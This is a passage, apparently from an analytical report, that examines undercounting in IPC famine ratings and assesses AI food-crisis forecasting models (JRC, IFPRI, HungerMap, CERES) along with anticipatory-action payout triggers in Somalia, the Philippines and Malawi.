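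Caution is the most plausible general explanation, because the undercounting appears in most of the 15 countries and their governments can't all have wanted the same thing. But the link between undercounting and conflicting data doesn't rule out pressure. Maxwell and Hailey found interference most blatant where data were weakest, and an official who wants a low figure can more easily argue for one when the indicators disagree. The study also provides little evidence about famine, since only one area in its sample was in Phase 5.

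Rose and Collins (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of the CARI and IPC Food Security Assessment Systems*, made a similar comparison for the World Food Programme (WFP), which classifies each surveyed household with a fixed formula called CARI. In 1,044 areas of 11 countries, an average of 42 percent of people were classified as in need under the formula, compared with 29 percent in Phase 3 or worse under IPC. This comparison offers only partial confirmation because the formula shares several indicators with IPC and often uses the same surveys. People interviewed for the study also worried that the formula overestimates hunger.

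Rose and Collins suggest that political or other influence in the working groups might explain the gap, but say they can't know the cause. Their country results don't clearly support a political explanation. Maxwell and Hailey identified 18 constraints on honest analysis, and found all of them in South Sudan and 17 in Ethiopia. If pressure were the main cause, these two countries should have the largest gaps. But the gap was about 18 points in South Sudan and 10 in Ethiopia, compared with 32 in both Afghanistan and Pakistan.

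A better test would compare similar districts before and after an event that gives officials a reason to interfere, such as an election or the start of a war. If the gap widened only in the districts where officials had something to lose, caution would be a poor explanation. But outsiders can't easily run this test. Anyone can repeat the bunching test because the IPC ratings are public, but the survey indicators belong to the countries, and Lentz and colleagues were not allowed to share them. WFP also keeps its formula's results private in countries with an active IPC process, to avoid confusion. Publishing them would cause some, but it would also let journalists and donors see where a working group had departed furthest from the surveys.

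### How IPC responded

IPC asked the researchers for this scrutiny in 2021, according to the University of Illinois' *Global measures consistently underestimate food insecurity*. The Nature Food paper presents the main findings of the resulting evaluation. IPC's clearest response is the summary of that evaluation on its own website, reproduced by Baylis's research group, EDGE Lab (2024). The summary includes the unwelcome result that working groups on average identify fewer people in crisis than the researchers' reference points suggest.

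Other findings were more favorable to IPC. The groups' phase ratings were highly consistent with its manual, and the researchers found little evidence that groups systematically ignored any indicator. Projections were not consistently too high or too low compared with later IPC ratings. But that comparison can't detect a bias that affects both. If a group lowers its projection and its later rating by five points, the projection will look accurate.

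The summary also describes consensus as "idiosyncratic", meaning that groups treat the same indicators differently from case to case. *Inside the black box*, a related paper, reports some evidence that groups weight indicators differently over time, even for the same place. A district's rating could therefore improve because the analysts changed the weight they gave an indicator.

The researchers recommended that IPC review the cut-offs for its indicators, repeat the study after five years, and look into pairing an automated analysis with written documentation. In the Nature Food paper, they suggest that groups explain any large departure from the indicators. This would take little work and leave the decision to the analysts. In the invented district, the group would publish the 23 percent beside its own 18 percent and say that it had set aside the food consumption score because of the local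 diet. Nutrition specialists could then dispute that reason, and developers training a model on the rating could decide which number to use. A chair who had insisted on 18 percent without a technical reason would have to invent one and defend it in public.

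## AI models that forecast food crises

An AI model can forecast hunger without a working group, so it could still predict a crisis after a government has stopped the official analysis. But most of these models are trained on past IPC and FEWS NET ratings, including any that officials managed to raise or lower. The table lists five systems in use or being tested in 2026.

| System | What it predicts | How far ahead | Owner and backers | What is public |
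|---|---|---|---|---|
| JRC model | Whether an area will be in Phase 3 or worse | 3, 6 or 9 months | Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service | Code and data |
| IFPRI model | Whether an area will be in Phase 3 or worse | Up to 12 months | IFPRI, with money from Google.org | Test results and maps |
| HungerMap Live | Share of people eating too little | 30 to 60 days | WFP, with modelling support from Google | Forecast maps |
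| News model | A district's IPC phase | Up to 12 months | A research team, with support from Google.org | Weekly forecasts planned |
| CERES | Chance that a country will reach Phase 3, 4 or 5 | 90 days | Northflow Technologies, a Norwegian company | Code, forecasts and past predictions |

Google or its charity, Google.org, supports three of the five models. Nothing suggests that Google has tried to influence a forecast, but FEWS NET's shutdown in 2025 showed the risk of a monitor relying on one backer. None of the five has yet been shown to forecast famine.

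### From raw data to a probability

The JRC model has the fullest technical account, *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (Machefer, Ronco and colleagues, 2026), published in November. Chungmann Kim, a co-author who works in the IPC's support unit, helped review and edit the text. The paper carries a disclaimer that its views aren't necessarily those of the United Nations, so it is not an IPC endorsement.

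The researchers built a dataset with a row for each area and month in 80 countries from 2007 to 2024. It has two sets of labels, one from IPC and the Cadre Harmonisé and one from FEWS NET. A label is 1 if the area was in Phase 3 or worse and 0 otherwise. The IPC label is missing from 87 percent of rows and the FEWS NET label from 81 percent.

One version of the model, which uses a method called gradient boosting, turns the raw data into a probability in five steps:

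1. The researchers convert measurements into inputs. For rainfall, they average satellite estimates over the past year, giving more weight to the growing season and to recent weeks, and compare the result with what is normal for the area. They also count violent events and measure how far food prices are above their usual level.
2. They add the area's last known rating.
3. A statistical filter keeps the 20 to 50 inputs that best predict the label without duplicating one another.
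4. An algorithm fits several hundred decision trees. Each tree asks a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether prices are unusually high, and adds a small number to the area's score or subtracts one. Each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. If an input is missing, the tree has a default branch for it.
5. The model converts the final score *s* into a probability, *p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*)).

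A hypothetical district might start with a score of −0.4, which corresponds to a 40 percent chance of crisis, about the average in the IPC test data. If poor rain, high prices and a previous rating of Phase 3 together add 1.25, the score becomes 0.85 and the probability rises to 70 percent.

To test the model, the researchers trained it on data up to a certain date, forecast the next four months, then moved the date forward and repeated this. This is close to how an agency would use it. The model did receive a little information from after the cutoff date, because the researchers had filled gaps in the price data partly with later prices, but they expect the effect to be minor.

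The researchers compared the model with a naive forecast that repeats the last known rating. They also tested TabPFN, a neural network that other researchers had already trained to make predictions from tables. The results below are for forecasts three months ahead. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is the label, so lower is better.

| Forecast | Correct, IPC labels | Brier score, IPC labels | Correct, FEWS NET labels | Brier score, FEWS NET labels |
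|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 87% | 0.10 | 90% | 0.08 |
| Gradient boosting | 85% | 0.11 | 87% | 0.10 |
| Repeat the last rating | 84% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.10 |

The models are only slightly better than a naive forecast that repeats each area's last rating, and on FEWS NET's labels gradient boosting is right less often than the naive forecast. The naive forecast is hard to beat because most areas keep the same rating from one round to the next. In areas whose IPC rating did change during the study, TabPFN was right 78 percent of the time and the naive forecast 74 percent.

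The Brier scores make the models look better than they are because, as Machefer and colleagues acknowledge, the naive forecast can only be 0 or 1. A forecaster who repeated the last IPC rating but gave it an 84 percent chance of being right would have a Brier score of 0.84 × 0.16, or about 0.13, which is much closer to the models' scores. The same adjustment gives about 0.09 on FEWS NET's labels, which is between the two models' scores.

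Performance also varies widely between countries. The next table compares gradient boosting with a constant forecast equal to each country's average crisis rate over the test period. The constant forecast has an unfair advantage, because nobody knows that average in advance, but a useful model should usually come close to it or beat it.

| Country and labels | Ratings at Phase 3 or worse | Model's Brier score | Constant forecast's Brier score |
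|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, FEWS NET | 9.1% | 0.037 | 0.083 |
| Sudan, IPC | 51.8% | 0.213 | 0.250 |
| South Sudan, IPC | 94.8% | 0.047 | 0.049 |
| Somalia, FEWS NET | 35.5% | 0.265 | 0.229 |
| Afghanistan, FEWS NET | 29.3% | 0.290 | 0.207 |

The model did well in Kenya. In South Sudan, nearly every area was in crisis throughout, so always predicting a crisis could have matched the model's excellent score. In Somalia and Afghanistan, the model did worse than that constant forecast.

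The researchers also tried to forecast Phase 4 or worse, and which areas would fall into crisis, but neither forecast worked well enough to pursue. In half of the test periods, fewer than 5 percent of cases were positive, so the models had little to learn from. The disputes in Pibor, Tigray and Zamzam were all about the most severe phases, which this model can't yet forecast.

The model still works without the last IPC rating. On the larger of the two datasets, removing that input lowered performance by at most 7 percentage points on any measure. An agency could therefore produce forecasts for a country that has no new IPC ratings, such as Ethiopia, but it could not check them against new ratings.

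### What predicts a crisis and what causes one

Machefer and colleagues also measured how much each input contributed to the forecasts. Economic conditions and weather affecting farming together accounted for about 57 percent, and conflict for about 13 percent. Conflict's smaller share does not necessarily mean that war matters little.

The researchers therefore ran a separate causal analysis. For each area, they identified months with a shock, when a condition such as violence or rainfall was much worse than usual, and estimated how much the shock raised the chance of a crisis three months later. They adjusted for other causes with two models, one predicting the crisis and the other predicting the shock. The estimate is sound if either model is right, provided that the analysis includes every important common cause of shocks and crises.

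A surge in violent events raised the chance of crisis by 1.7 or 4.9 percentage points, depending on the conflict database. A severe rainfall deficit raised it by 1.9 points and a food price spike by 1.0. The general level of food prices had no detectable effect, although it was the best single predictor. High prices help a model tell chronically hungry places from others, while a sudden outbreak of fighting helps explain why a place gets worse. The causal estimates are fairly fragile because an unmeasured factor of modest strength could account for them.

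An official who wants to play down a war's role in a food crisis could cite a ranking of predictors as scientific support. Anyone who publishes such a ranking should explain beside it that it does not rank causes.

### IFPRI's alerts

The inputs rank similarly in IFPRI's model, with weather and food prices well ahead of conflict, according to Food Security Portal's *Predicting Food Crisis*. The model uses more than 100 indicators of climate, economic stress, infrastructure and conflict, with IPC phases as labels. For an update in July 2026, the researchers trained it on data from the three years before 2025 and tested it on 2025 data from 52 countries. Three months ahead, it identified 87.4 percent of areas in Phase 3 or worse, and about 70 percent of its alerts were correct. For current conditions, it identified 92.9 percent, but only 61 percent of its alerts were correct.

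The portal also gives an accuracy of 55 percent for current conditions, which can't be a result of the same yes-or-no test. For every 100 areas in crisis, the model would miss 7 and raise about 59 false alarms, for a total of 66 errors. If those errors were 45 percent of all areas, there would be about 148 areas in total. Only 48 of them would not be in crisis, which is too few to produce 59 false alarms. The 55 percent may be the share of areas for which the model got the exact phase right, but the portal doesn't define the figure.

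The portal also lacks a comparison with a simple forecast. Its headline measure is the F2 score, which penalises missed crises more than false alarms. The model scores 0.83 to 0.84. Raising an alert everywhere would score 0.83 if half of the areas were in crisis, and 0.77 if 40 percent were. IFPRI could make its result much easier to judge by publishing the share of areas in crisis in 2025 and the score for a forecast that repeats each area's last rating.

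An earlier version had better results, catching 94.1 percent of crises with 77.5 percent of its alerts correct, according to CGIAR's *As famine data dries up, can AI step in?*. The newer test covers more countries and a different year, so its weaker results don't necessarily mean the model has got worse. Food Security Portal's *Kicking Off the Google.org Project* describes related work on food price forecasts, a study of Myanmar and a dashboard for policymakers.

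### HungerMap and the phone surveys

HungerMap differs from the first two systems because its labels come from households rather than from a working group. Interviewers ask families what they ate over the past week, and the model predicts the share with insufficient food consumption. WFP's *HungerMap LIVE* (2021) lists the inputs of an early version, including the latest survey result where there was one, conflict deaths, rainfall, vegetation, cereal prices and the brightness of lights at night. Springer Nature Research Communities' *Forecasting Trends in Food Insecurity with Real-Time Data* describes WFP's daily telephone data as free of subjective interpretation. The data avoid the bargaining of a working group, but officials can interfere with answers before any analyst sees them, as happened in Yemen.

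WFP released a new version in April 2026, with AI forecasts for 16 of the worst-affected countries. The release gives no accuracy figures. The Center for Global Development's *The Coming Humanitarian Data Drought*, which WFP's head of food security analysis helped write, reports that WFP and Google can forecast food consumption 30 days ahead with 95 percent accuracy. It doesn't define accuracy or compare the figure with any other.

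This figure may be less impressive than it sounds. In Nigeria and Chad, WFP reports food consumption as an average over the past 90 days. If the 95 percent refers to such averages, two thirds of the interviews behind next month's number have already taken place by the day of the forecast, so repeating today's number would also be very accurate.

The 90-day average comes from *Filling survey gaps in food security monitoring* (Kopp, Ishida and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested several models on states and provinces whose survey results they had withheld from the models. One was XGBoost, the type of gradient boosting that WFP uses for HungerMap. Its estimates for Nigeria were off by 5 percentage points on average, which is accurate enough to be useful where there is no survey. But its 95 percent intervals, which should contain the true value 95 percent of the time, contained it only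 25 percent of the time in Nigeria and 19 percent in Chad.

The researchers constructed those intervals themselves, so the result doesn't show that HungerMap's own are equally poor, but it does show how misleading a narrow interval can be. The XGBoost intervals for Nigeria averaged less than 4 points wide. The intervals from the researchers' preferred model contained the truth 99 percent of the time but averaged 34 points wide. An estimate of 30 percent might then mean anything from 13 to 47 percent, which is too vague to decide between neighbouring states but better reflects what anyone knows without a survey.

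WFP already uses HungerMap to direct aid. Simon Renk, who heads its food security analysis in Somalia, said the platform had helped staff identify urgent need in Burhakaba district, where WFP then gave food to 48,000 people (Steinberg, 2026, *In Somalia, AI is helping deliver food to hungry families*). "We knew it prior", Renk said of the malnutrition there. The example is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many other districts the forecasts missed or whether local staff would have chosen Burhakaba anyway. Steinberg also reports that WFP can reach only one in ten Somalis in need, so even with an earlier warning, it often has to choose who goes without food.

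### Models that read the news

News reports appear daily, so they can give a model more recent information than a survey, which may be months old. *Reading between the lines*, by Balashankar, Zimmer and colleagues, describes a model that draws on more than 11 million articles published between 1980 and 2020. The researchers identified nearly 170 terms linked to food crises, such as pests, drought and rising prices, and measured how often articles mentioned them in connection with each district. The model uses these counts to predict each district's food insecurity phase every month, up to a year ahead, in 37 countries.

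The paper's example is Yambio county in South Sudan, where an invasive caterpillar, the fall armyworm, destroyed crops. News mentions of pests peaked in September 2016, five months before the county's rating went from Phase 2 to Phase 3. The model predicted the change three months ahead, while satellite readings of vegetation gave only one month's notice. An analyst can also trace the warning back to the articles behind it, which is harder with many other models. But a single success chosen afterwards is weak evidence of how often the model is right.

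Balashankar and colleagues report 46 percent higher accuracy than existing systems, but don't give the accuracy of their model or of those systems. The gain could mean a rise from 30 to 44 percent, or from 60 to 88 percent. News coverage is also thin in places reporters can't reach, and surveyors often can't reach them either.

The World Bank's ZeroHungerAI takes a similar approach, using language models to turn local news into frequent indicators of hunger, according to Dodd and Alterman in *AI and Global Food Security*. They also describe a model that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed with Kenya's drought agency to forecast child malnutrition. The model is internal to the Kenyan government, so outsiders can't compare its forecasts with what officials publish.

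### CERES and its promise to publish every forecast

CERES is a much simpler model with a more ambitious publishing policy. Pedersen (2026) describes how it produces weekly forecasts for 43 countries from data on rainfall, vegetation, conflict, IPC ratings, food consumption and cereal prices. Pedersen founded the company that runs CERES and sells subscriptions to some of its services.

The JRC and IFPRI teams trained their models on past cases, but Pedersen set the coefficients in CERES himself, guided by published research and 87 past cases. His worked example is a country in Phase 3 with a combined stress score of 0.45. The formula starts at −2.10, then adds 5.80 × 0.45 for the combined stress and 2.40 × 0.50 for the IPC phase. The total is 1.71, which corresponds to an 85 percent chance of Phase 3 or worse in 90 days. If the country were rated Phase 2 and nothing else changed, the chance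 would fall to about 68 percent, so an understated rating directly lowers the forecast.

Pedersen checked the model against four severe crises: Somalia in 2011, South Sudan in 2017, Yemen in 2021 and Tigray in 2022. The model gave its highest alert for all four. But he already knew about these crises when he set the model's coefficients, and he says the checks are no evidence that it can forecast future ones. The outcome for Tigray must also have come from a source other than a new IPC analysis, since IPC published none for Ethiopia in 2022.

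Pedersen's publishing commitment is more valuable than the model. The system gives each forecast a date and an identifier and adds it to a public record that he has promised never to edit. He also announced which scores he would report and when, starting with Brier scores in June 2026 and the reliability of the highest alerts in September, so anyone can hold him to those dates. If a larger agency made the same commitment, it could no longer quietly drop an embarrassing forecast.

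CERES counts a forecast as right if IPC reports Phase 3 or worse within 30 days of the target date, and it counts every other result as no crisis. Read literally, this rule would treat a correct warning as a false alarm if IPC published nothing about the country. CERES should instead mark such cases as unscored and report how many there are.

### FEWS NET's case for keeping analysts

FEWS NET uses machine learning and satellite data but leaves the rating to people (Button, 2026, *AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises*). Its engineers use AI to clean and combine data, and language models to search thousands of old reports for the links that analysts drew between events and hunger. In the long term, it plans to build a system that uses a database of past assumptions to guide field analysts through a forecast.

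Button mainly argues that data need local interpretation. FEWS NET once tried to count livestock in East Africa from satellite images taken at noon, when the cattle were standing under trees. A model could have counted no cattle, but someone who knew the herders would have suspected a mistake. Models also perform poorly on events unlike anything in their training data, such as the war in Ukraine, which disrupted wheat and fertiliser exports.

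FEWS NET has an obvious interest in arguing that nobody can replace it, but some of the people building the models agree. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine learning for food security* (Anderson, Becker-Reshef and colleagues, 2026) recommends using AI selectively and under expert supervision. Its co-authors include Yanyan Liu, who leads IFPRI's project, Mélissande Machefer of the JRC, and FEWS NET staff. They favour AI for weather, crops and satellite images, where data are plentiful, and are more wary of using it to predict hunger directly.

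University of Maryland's *AI can help predict food crises, experts advise caution* reports that representative surveys in East Africa in 2022 did not show how severe the hunger was. Analysts knew that the household hunger scale had weaknesses there, so they also looked at debts, livestock sales and the condition of animals, and recognised the crisis early. A model trained on the surveys would probably have missed it. But the freedom to override a survey also allows a working group under pressure to set aside inconvenient data, as Sudan's did in 2024.

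Button also argues that analysts can be held accountable because they can explain their assumptions. FEWS NET publishes detailed reasoning, but its officials did not answer reporters' questions about the retracted Gaza alert, and it stopped covering three countries in 2026 without a specific public explanation. A model with open code and a permanent record of forecasts would be easier to check in some ways, but neither the code nor the record would make anyone responsible for acting on a wrong forecast.

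The strongest arguments for AI models are speed and cost. CERES takes at most 90 seconds to update its forecasts for 43 countries, while an IPC analysis usually takes one to three months. Food Tank's *Seeing the Signs* (2025) predicts that more frequent data and advances in AI will give agencies more time to respond. A model also applies the same weights everywhere, whereas working groups can weigh the same indicator differently from one round to the next. Liu told Devex that IFPRI's model could help fill gaps in conflict areas "where we cannot send people to go" (quoted in IFPRI's *As famine data dries up, can AI step in?*).

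A model's running cost doesn't include the cost of the surveys and ratings it learns from. The available results also support a limited role for models. The JRC model adds little to the most recent rating where good ratings exist. Planners can still use its forecasts where good ratings are missing, but those forecasts are much less certain. For now, agencies should publish model forecasts beside the analysts' ratings and have the analysts explain large differences. A fairer comparison would have analysts and models record forecasts for the same districts on the same day, then score both against surveys that neither had used.

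### Fewer surveys to learn from

Such a comparison is getting harder to run. WFP carried out 1.1 million household interviews in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025, according to the Center for Global Development. Real-time monitoring, the source of HungerMap's best data, operated in 35 WFP offices in 2022 but only 18 in 2025. Many teams now survey households once a year instead of twice. In Sudan, fewer than half of the malnutrition surveys planned for 2025 took place.

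The decline has continued in 2026, according to the World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* (2026). In the March round of the Cadre Harmonisé, only two of 18 countries had new primary data to support the analysis. Some agencies have disbanded interviewer networks that took years to build, so the surveys may not restart quickly even if funding returns.

The availability of food security data on the UN's main humanitarian data platform rose by 14 percent in 2025, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Changes to data availability on HDX in 2025*. The World Bank notes that food security was still the weakest of the platform's six data categories. The availability measure reflects whether datasets are available and up to date, so a survey of 500 households can count as much as one of 5,000.

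As part of its cuts, WFP has stopped monitoring some areas that it considered less vulnerable. A model trained on the remaining data will have few examples of a fairly safe district getting worse, which is the kind of change an early warning should catch. Its forecasts will also start from older survey results. Spreading the cuts evenly would have done limited damage, because 27 percent fewer interviews would make margins of error about 17 percent wider.

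Missing surveys can make a model look more accurate. Without new interviews, analysts have to rely more on rainfall, prices and earlier ratings. A model that uses the same inputs will then predict the analysts' ratings well. Its test score could improve even as its predictions and those ratings reflect what families are eating less accurately.

The World Bank estimates that about 44 million of the 335 million people in crisis in 2025 lived in countries without usable data. The 44 million figure comes partly from a model, and there is little data from those countries to check it against.

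Frequent measurement seems to matter most for child malnutrition, which earlier models predicted poorly from satellite and similar data. In *High-frequency monitoring enables machine learning–based forecasting of acute child malnutrition*, Constenla-Villoslada, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether regularly adding new malnutrition measurements to the training data would help, and found that it made forecasting possible. Better algorithms are therefore unlikely to make up for the lost surveys.

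All of WFP's data collection costs about $30 million a year, a small fraction of a percent of humanitarian budgets. If donors won't pay for full coverage, they should at least fund surveys in randomly selected districts every year, including some that the models rate as safe. Otherwise nobody will find out when a model has wrongly rated a district as low-risk.

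## Forecasts that release aid money automatically

Aid agencies usually raise money after a crisis has begun, when they can show donors how many people need help. Under a newer approach called anticipatory action, they agree beforehand on a forecast, an amount of money and a plan for spending it. When the forecast reaches a fixed value, called the trigger, a fund pays out and the agencies start work. They might give herders cash before the pasture fails, or help families strengthen their houses before a typhoon.

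The trigger is meant to remove the need for a political decision during a crisis. Officials set the threshold in a calmer period, when nobody knows who will gain from it. But a trigger also ties money to a particular number, so anyone who wants the payment, or wants to avoid admitting a crisis, knows which number to change.

The sums are still small. The Central Emergency Response Fund, managed by the UN's humanitarian office (OCHA), spent just over $60 million on anticipatory pilots in the two years to June 2022. That was less than 6 percent of the fund's spending, according to *Anticipatory action* (2022), an article by OCHA staff. *The Changing Face of Accountability in Humanitarianism* (van den Homberg, Gevaert and Georgiadou, 2020) cites a figure of about $30 billion for all humanitarian spending in 2017. OCHA's pilots, which averaged about $30 million a year, would be about 0.1 percent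 of that total. The Red Cross, WFP and others run similar schemes, so the full share is larger.

### Somalia's trigger

OCHA's first pilot was for drought in Somalia. Its trigger used IPC projections from FEWS NET and the FAO unit that ran the IPC there. Analysts made the projections, and OCHA then applied a formula to them. OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Somalia* (2021) gives the rule, which releases money if

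*P*₃ > 20% and (*R* ≥ 5% or *P*₄ > 2.5%)

Here *P*₃ is the projected share of people in Phase 3 or worse, *P*₄ is the share in Phase 4 or worse, and *R* is the projected rise in *P*₃.

*Anticipatory Action Plan For Drought in Somalia* (2020) was worded more loosely. It joined the three conditions with "AND" and "OR" but no brackets, so a reader could take it to mean that 2.5 percent in Phase 4 was enough on its own. Neither document explains whether the 5 percent rise is in percentage points or relative to the earlier figure. A rise from 20 to 22 percent would fail on the first reading, because it is only 2 points, but pass on the second, because it is a 10 percent increase.

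In June 2020 the projection put 22 percent of Somalis in Phase 3 or worse, and OCHA released $15 million. It would have released nothing if the figure had been two points lower. FAO had an interest in the result because the plan named it to carry out several of the activities, though nobody has suggested that analysts raised the figure.

Gettliffe (2021), in *Learning from the Anticipatory Action Pilot in Somalia*, attributes the expected hunger to locusts, floods and Covid-19 rather than drought. The plan included a safeguard for this problem. Before any release, the UN's humanitarian coordinator had to hold a meeting to ask whether other data disagreed with the forecast and whether drought was the main reason for reaching the trigger.

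OCHA paid anyway, arguing that acting should be the default once the trigger was reached and that the risk to people had risen whatever the cause. It also wanted to learn from using the scheme. The first two reasons are good, but the third has nothing to do with need in Somalia. Officials could have refused under the same plan, so the decision was still theirs. The choice also left agencies struggling to adapt measures designed for drought, and Gettliffe found it unclear how far their work had prevented harm.

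OCHA's head, not the formula, sets the amount after the coordinator estimates how many people are at risk and what the plan would cost. Approval of the money should come about two weeks after the meeting.

### How OCHA reviews models

OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data in The Hague designs triggers and assesses the models behind them. In 2019 it drafted a peer review process with three steps: checking that a model is ready for review, reviewing it, and reporting the results. It updated the process in 2021. The centre says outside experts judge whether the model is technically sound, ethical and relevant to humanitarian work.

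Outside reviewers matter because the centre would otherwise be checking some of its own work. The UK Government Actuary's Department helped carry out a separate evaluation of a trigger based on dry spells in Malawi, which the Centre for Humanitarian Data lists among its resources. But a review of a formula can't show whether the numbers fed into it were produced honestly. Reviewers could have fixed the missing brackets in Somalia's trigger without learning how analysts had arrived at 22 percent.

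### The Red Cross typhoon model

In the Philippines, the Red Cross uses a machine-learning model to release money before a typhoon lands. For each municipality, the model predicts whether the typhoon will completely destroy more than 10 percent of the houses. The Netherlands Red Cross's data team, 510, built the model and trained it on 27 past typhoons, using counts of destroyed houses as labels. Its roughly 40 inputs include wind speed, rainfall, the slope of the land, poverty, and roof and wall materials.

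Twenty-seven typhoons is a small sample for a model with 40 inputs. Each typhoon struck many municipalities, so the model had far more than 27 cases to learn from, but municipalities hit by the same storm are not independent cases. The developers also preferred false alarms to missed damage when choosing a model.

The model selects municipalities without human involvement, and local committees then help choose the households. The Red Cross approved the scheme in November 2019 and used it a month later for Typhoon Kammuri.

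Several organizations share responsibility for an error. Van den Homberg, who works for 510, and colleagues write that the developers are primarily responsible for the design. But the German and Philippine Red Cross shared the critical decisions, and government agencies had some influence through a technical working group. The team voluntarily submitted the model to OCHA's peer review. A committee of Red Cross bodies has more power over the model, because the scheme can't draw on the emergency fund without the committee's approval. Approval lasts two years, and after each use the Red Cross has to evaluate the trigger and submit a revised plan.

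If the typhoon misses, the Philippine Red Cross does not have to return the money. This is sensible, because staff would hesitate to act if they feared having to repay it after a false alarm, and the plan favours measures that are useful even without a storm. Failing to help a town that the model wrongly rated as safe is more serious. The residents may never learn of the rating, and nobody had a formal duty to answer to them while the system was being designed. Donors pay for evaluations that ask communities for their views, but these take place after the storm.

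### Malawi's drought insurance

African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency with its own insurance company, sells drought cover to governments. The policy that Malawi bought for the 2015–16 season paid out according to a model's estimate of drought damage, based on that season's rainfall. The estimate was not a forecast, but it determined the payout much as a forecast would.

The model first compares satellite rainfall with the water that a chosen crop needs in each ten-day period. Where the crop went short, it estimates how many people were affected and what helping them would cost. Malawi's policy covered part of any cost above $58.58 million, which corresponded to about 1.39 million people. Malawi paid a premium of $4.7 million. From the insurer's data, Reeves (2017), in *The wrong model for resilience*, calculated that the payout was roughly

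0.27 × (estimated cost − $58.58 million), up to $30 million

Reeves wrote for ActionAid, a charity that opposes this kind of insurance. The British government, which helped finance the insurer, commissioned another account, e-Pact's *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity (ARC)* (2017). The two accounts agree on most of the timeline.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2016 | The model's final count is about 20,000 people, too few for a payout. Malawian officials refuse to sign the report. |
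| May 2016 | The government, with UN support, finds that 6.5 million people need food aid. Field checks are under way. |
| August–September 2016 | Researchers survey farmers across the country. |
| November 2016 | The insurer announces a payout of about $8.1 million. |
| January 2017 | Malawi receives the money. |

Malawi had expected any payout in May 2016, so the money came about eight months late. It covered 2 percent of the estimated $395 million cost of the response.

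The insurer traced the error to the variety of maize in the model. The model assumed one that takes 120 to 140 days to mature, but many farmers had switched to one that takes about 90. A three-week dry spell struck while the faster maize was flowering, and the heavy rain that followed came too late to save it. For the slower maize in the model, that rain made up for much of the shortage. Correcting the variety raised the count to about 2 million people, and African Risk Capacity (2016) said the corrected model gave a reasonable picture of conditions on the ground.

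The government was partly to blame. Its technical team had helped set up the model, while its farm programme was giving out free fast-maturing seed in anticipation of an El Niño year.

e-Pact considered the wrong kind of maize a significant factor in the failure but could not confirm that it was the full explanation. The survey found low yields for both kinds, and many farmers blamed the heat, which the model left out. Reeves reports that an earlier analysis by the insurer found that changing the maize in the model would raise the count, but not enough to trigger a payout. The count passed the threshold after the insurer used the researchers' finding that 60 percent of the maize was the faster kind.

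Even the corrected count was less than a third of the government's 6.5 million. The two figures measure different things, because the model was meant to isolate the effect of one season's rain, while the government also counted people made hungry by high prices or earlier disasters.

### Correcting a model or giving in to a client

A correction is justified if someone can demonstrate the error without mentioning the payout. Correcting the maize assumption largely meets that standard, because researchers could ask farmers what they had planted. An insurer that changes the result to keep a client's business or avoid embarrassment is giving in to the client.

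In September 2016 Malawi's finance minister told a newspaper that the two sides had agreed on $4 million, which sounds like bargaining. Reeves also heard that the World Bank had pressed for a payout to protect the reputation of climate insurance. The insurer denied negotiating and said it had only agreed to change the crop.

The insurer probably calculated the final sum rather than inventing it. In the formula above, a payout of $8.1 million implies an estimated cost of about $88.6 million. At the policy's rate of roughly $42 a person, that is 2.1 million people, close to the corrected count. But the insurer could still have chosen which assumptions to revisit, since it knew of several other weaknesses, including the missing temperatures. An insurer that wants to satisfy a client can correct real errors only until the result is acceptable.

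The correction was probably justified, but outsiders had little reason to trust it because the insurer had no agreed process for reviewing a payout decision and did not publish the farm survey. The correction would have been more convincing if the insurer had also rechecked crops in Mauritania, Niger and Senegal, which it had paid the year before, since that check might have shown that it had paid too much.

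Germany, another of the insurer's backers, objected to setting a precedent for negotiating payouts when a policy's conditions had not been met. The worry was reasonable, because every client with a bad harvest would then have a reason to complain. But refusing to negotiate would have meant basing Malawi's payout on a crop assumption known to be wrong. The insurer could have avoided this dilemma by writing a review into the policy, with a deadline and a list of the evidence that would count. It could also have tested how much the result depended on the choice of maize before selling the policy. GFDRR (2017), a disaster-risk programme at the World Bank, ran such tests on the model, but only after the dispute.

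Malawi did not renew its policy for the next season. It later bought cover again and received $11.2 million for the 2024 drought, according to AP's *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought* (2024).

### Where officials still have a choice

Someone has to set each threshold, and the choice depends on whether they would rather risk releasing money unnecessarily or missing a crisis. Under one trigger in Chad, OCHA would release money if forecasts gave a 42.5 percent chance of below-average rain across at least a fifth of the region. Even if the forecasts are well calibrated, a place with that probability will not have below-average rain more often than not. Releasing money at that threshold may still make sense if early aid is cheap and useful even when rainfall is normal, so setting it requires a judgement about spending as well as weather.

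Thresholds also go out of date. For April to June 2026, IPC (2026) projected that 31 percent of Somalis would be in Phase 3 or worse, including 1.88 million people in Phase 4, or nearly 10 percent of the population. Both figures are far above the 2020 thresholds. If such levels become normal, the old formula will no longer pick out unusual crises, and officials will have to negotiate a new one during a hunger emergency.

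The choice of data can matter as much as the threshold. Another Somali drought trigger, described in *QGIS Trigger Workflow for Somalia*, used FEWS NET's hunger projections until March 2025, then switched to IPC's, probably because FEWS NET was offline. In Malawi, officials wanted to use rain gauges but told Reeves that they could choose only among three sets of satellite data. The insurer later said that the satellite and gauge data agreed. Philippine rules from 2019 let local governments spend emergency money early if they predict that a disaster will affect 15 percent of their people. When van den Homberg and colleagues wrote, nobody had specified who should make the prediction or how, so a mayor could have looked for a forecast that reached 15 percent.

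Officials can also stop a payment after a forecast reaches the trigger. Red Cross plans that allow more than three days before a disaster should include a way to halt the work if the forecast changes, which makes sense when a storm turns away. African Risk Capacity withholds a payout until it approves the government's spending plan. In Somalia, the plan required the coordinator to ask whether any national data disagreed with the forecast, but didn't specify how much disagreement would justify refusing the payment. Some data nearly always disagree, so a government that wanted to avoid a drought finding could have presented a more favourable survey.

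## How an AI forecast could be bent, and what would prevent it

An interested party can change an AI forecast without touching the model's code, by interfering with the input data, the labels, the choice of target and threshold, the human override, the release, or the funding and hosting. The governments, armed groups and donors that have blocked, delayed or disputed famine findings have power over most of these.

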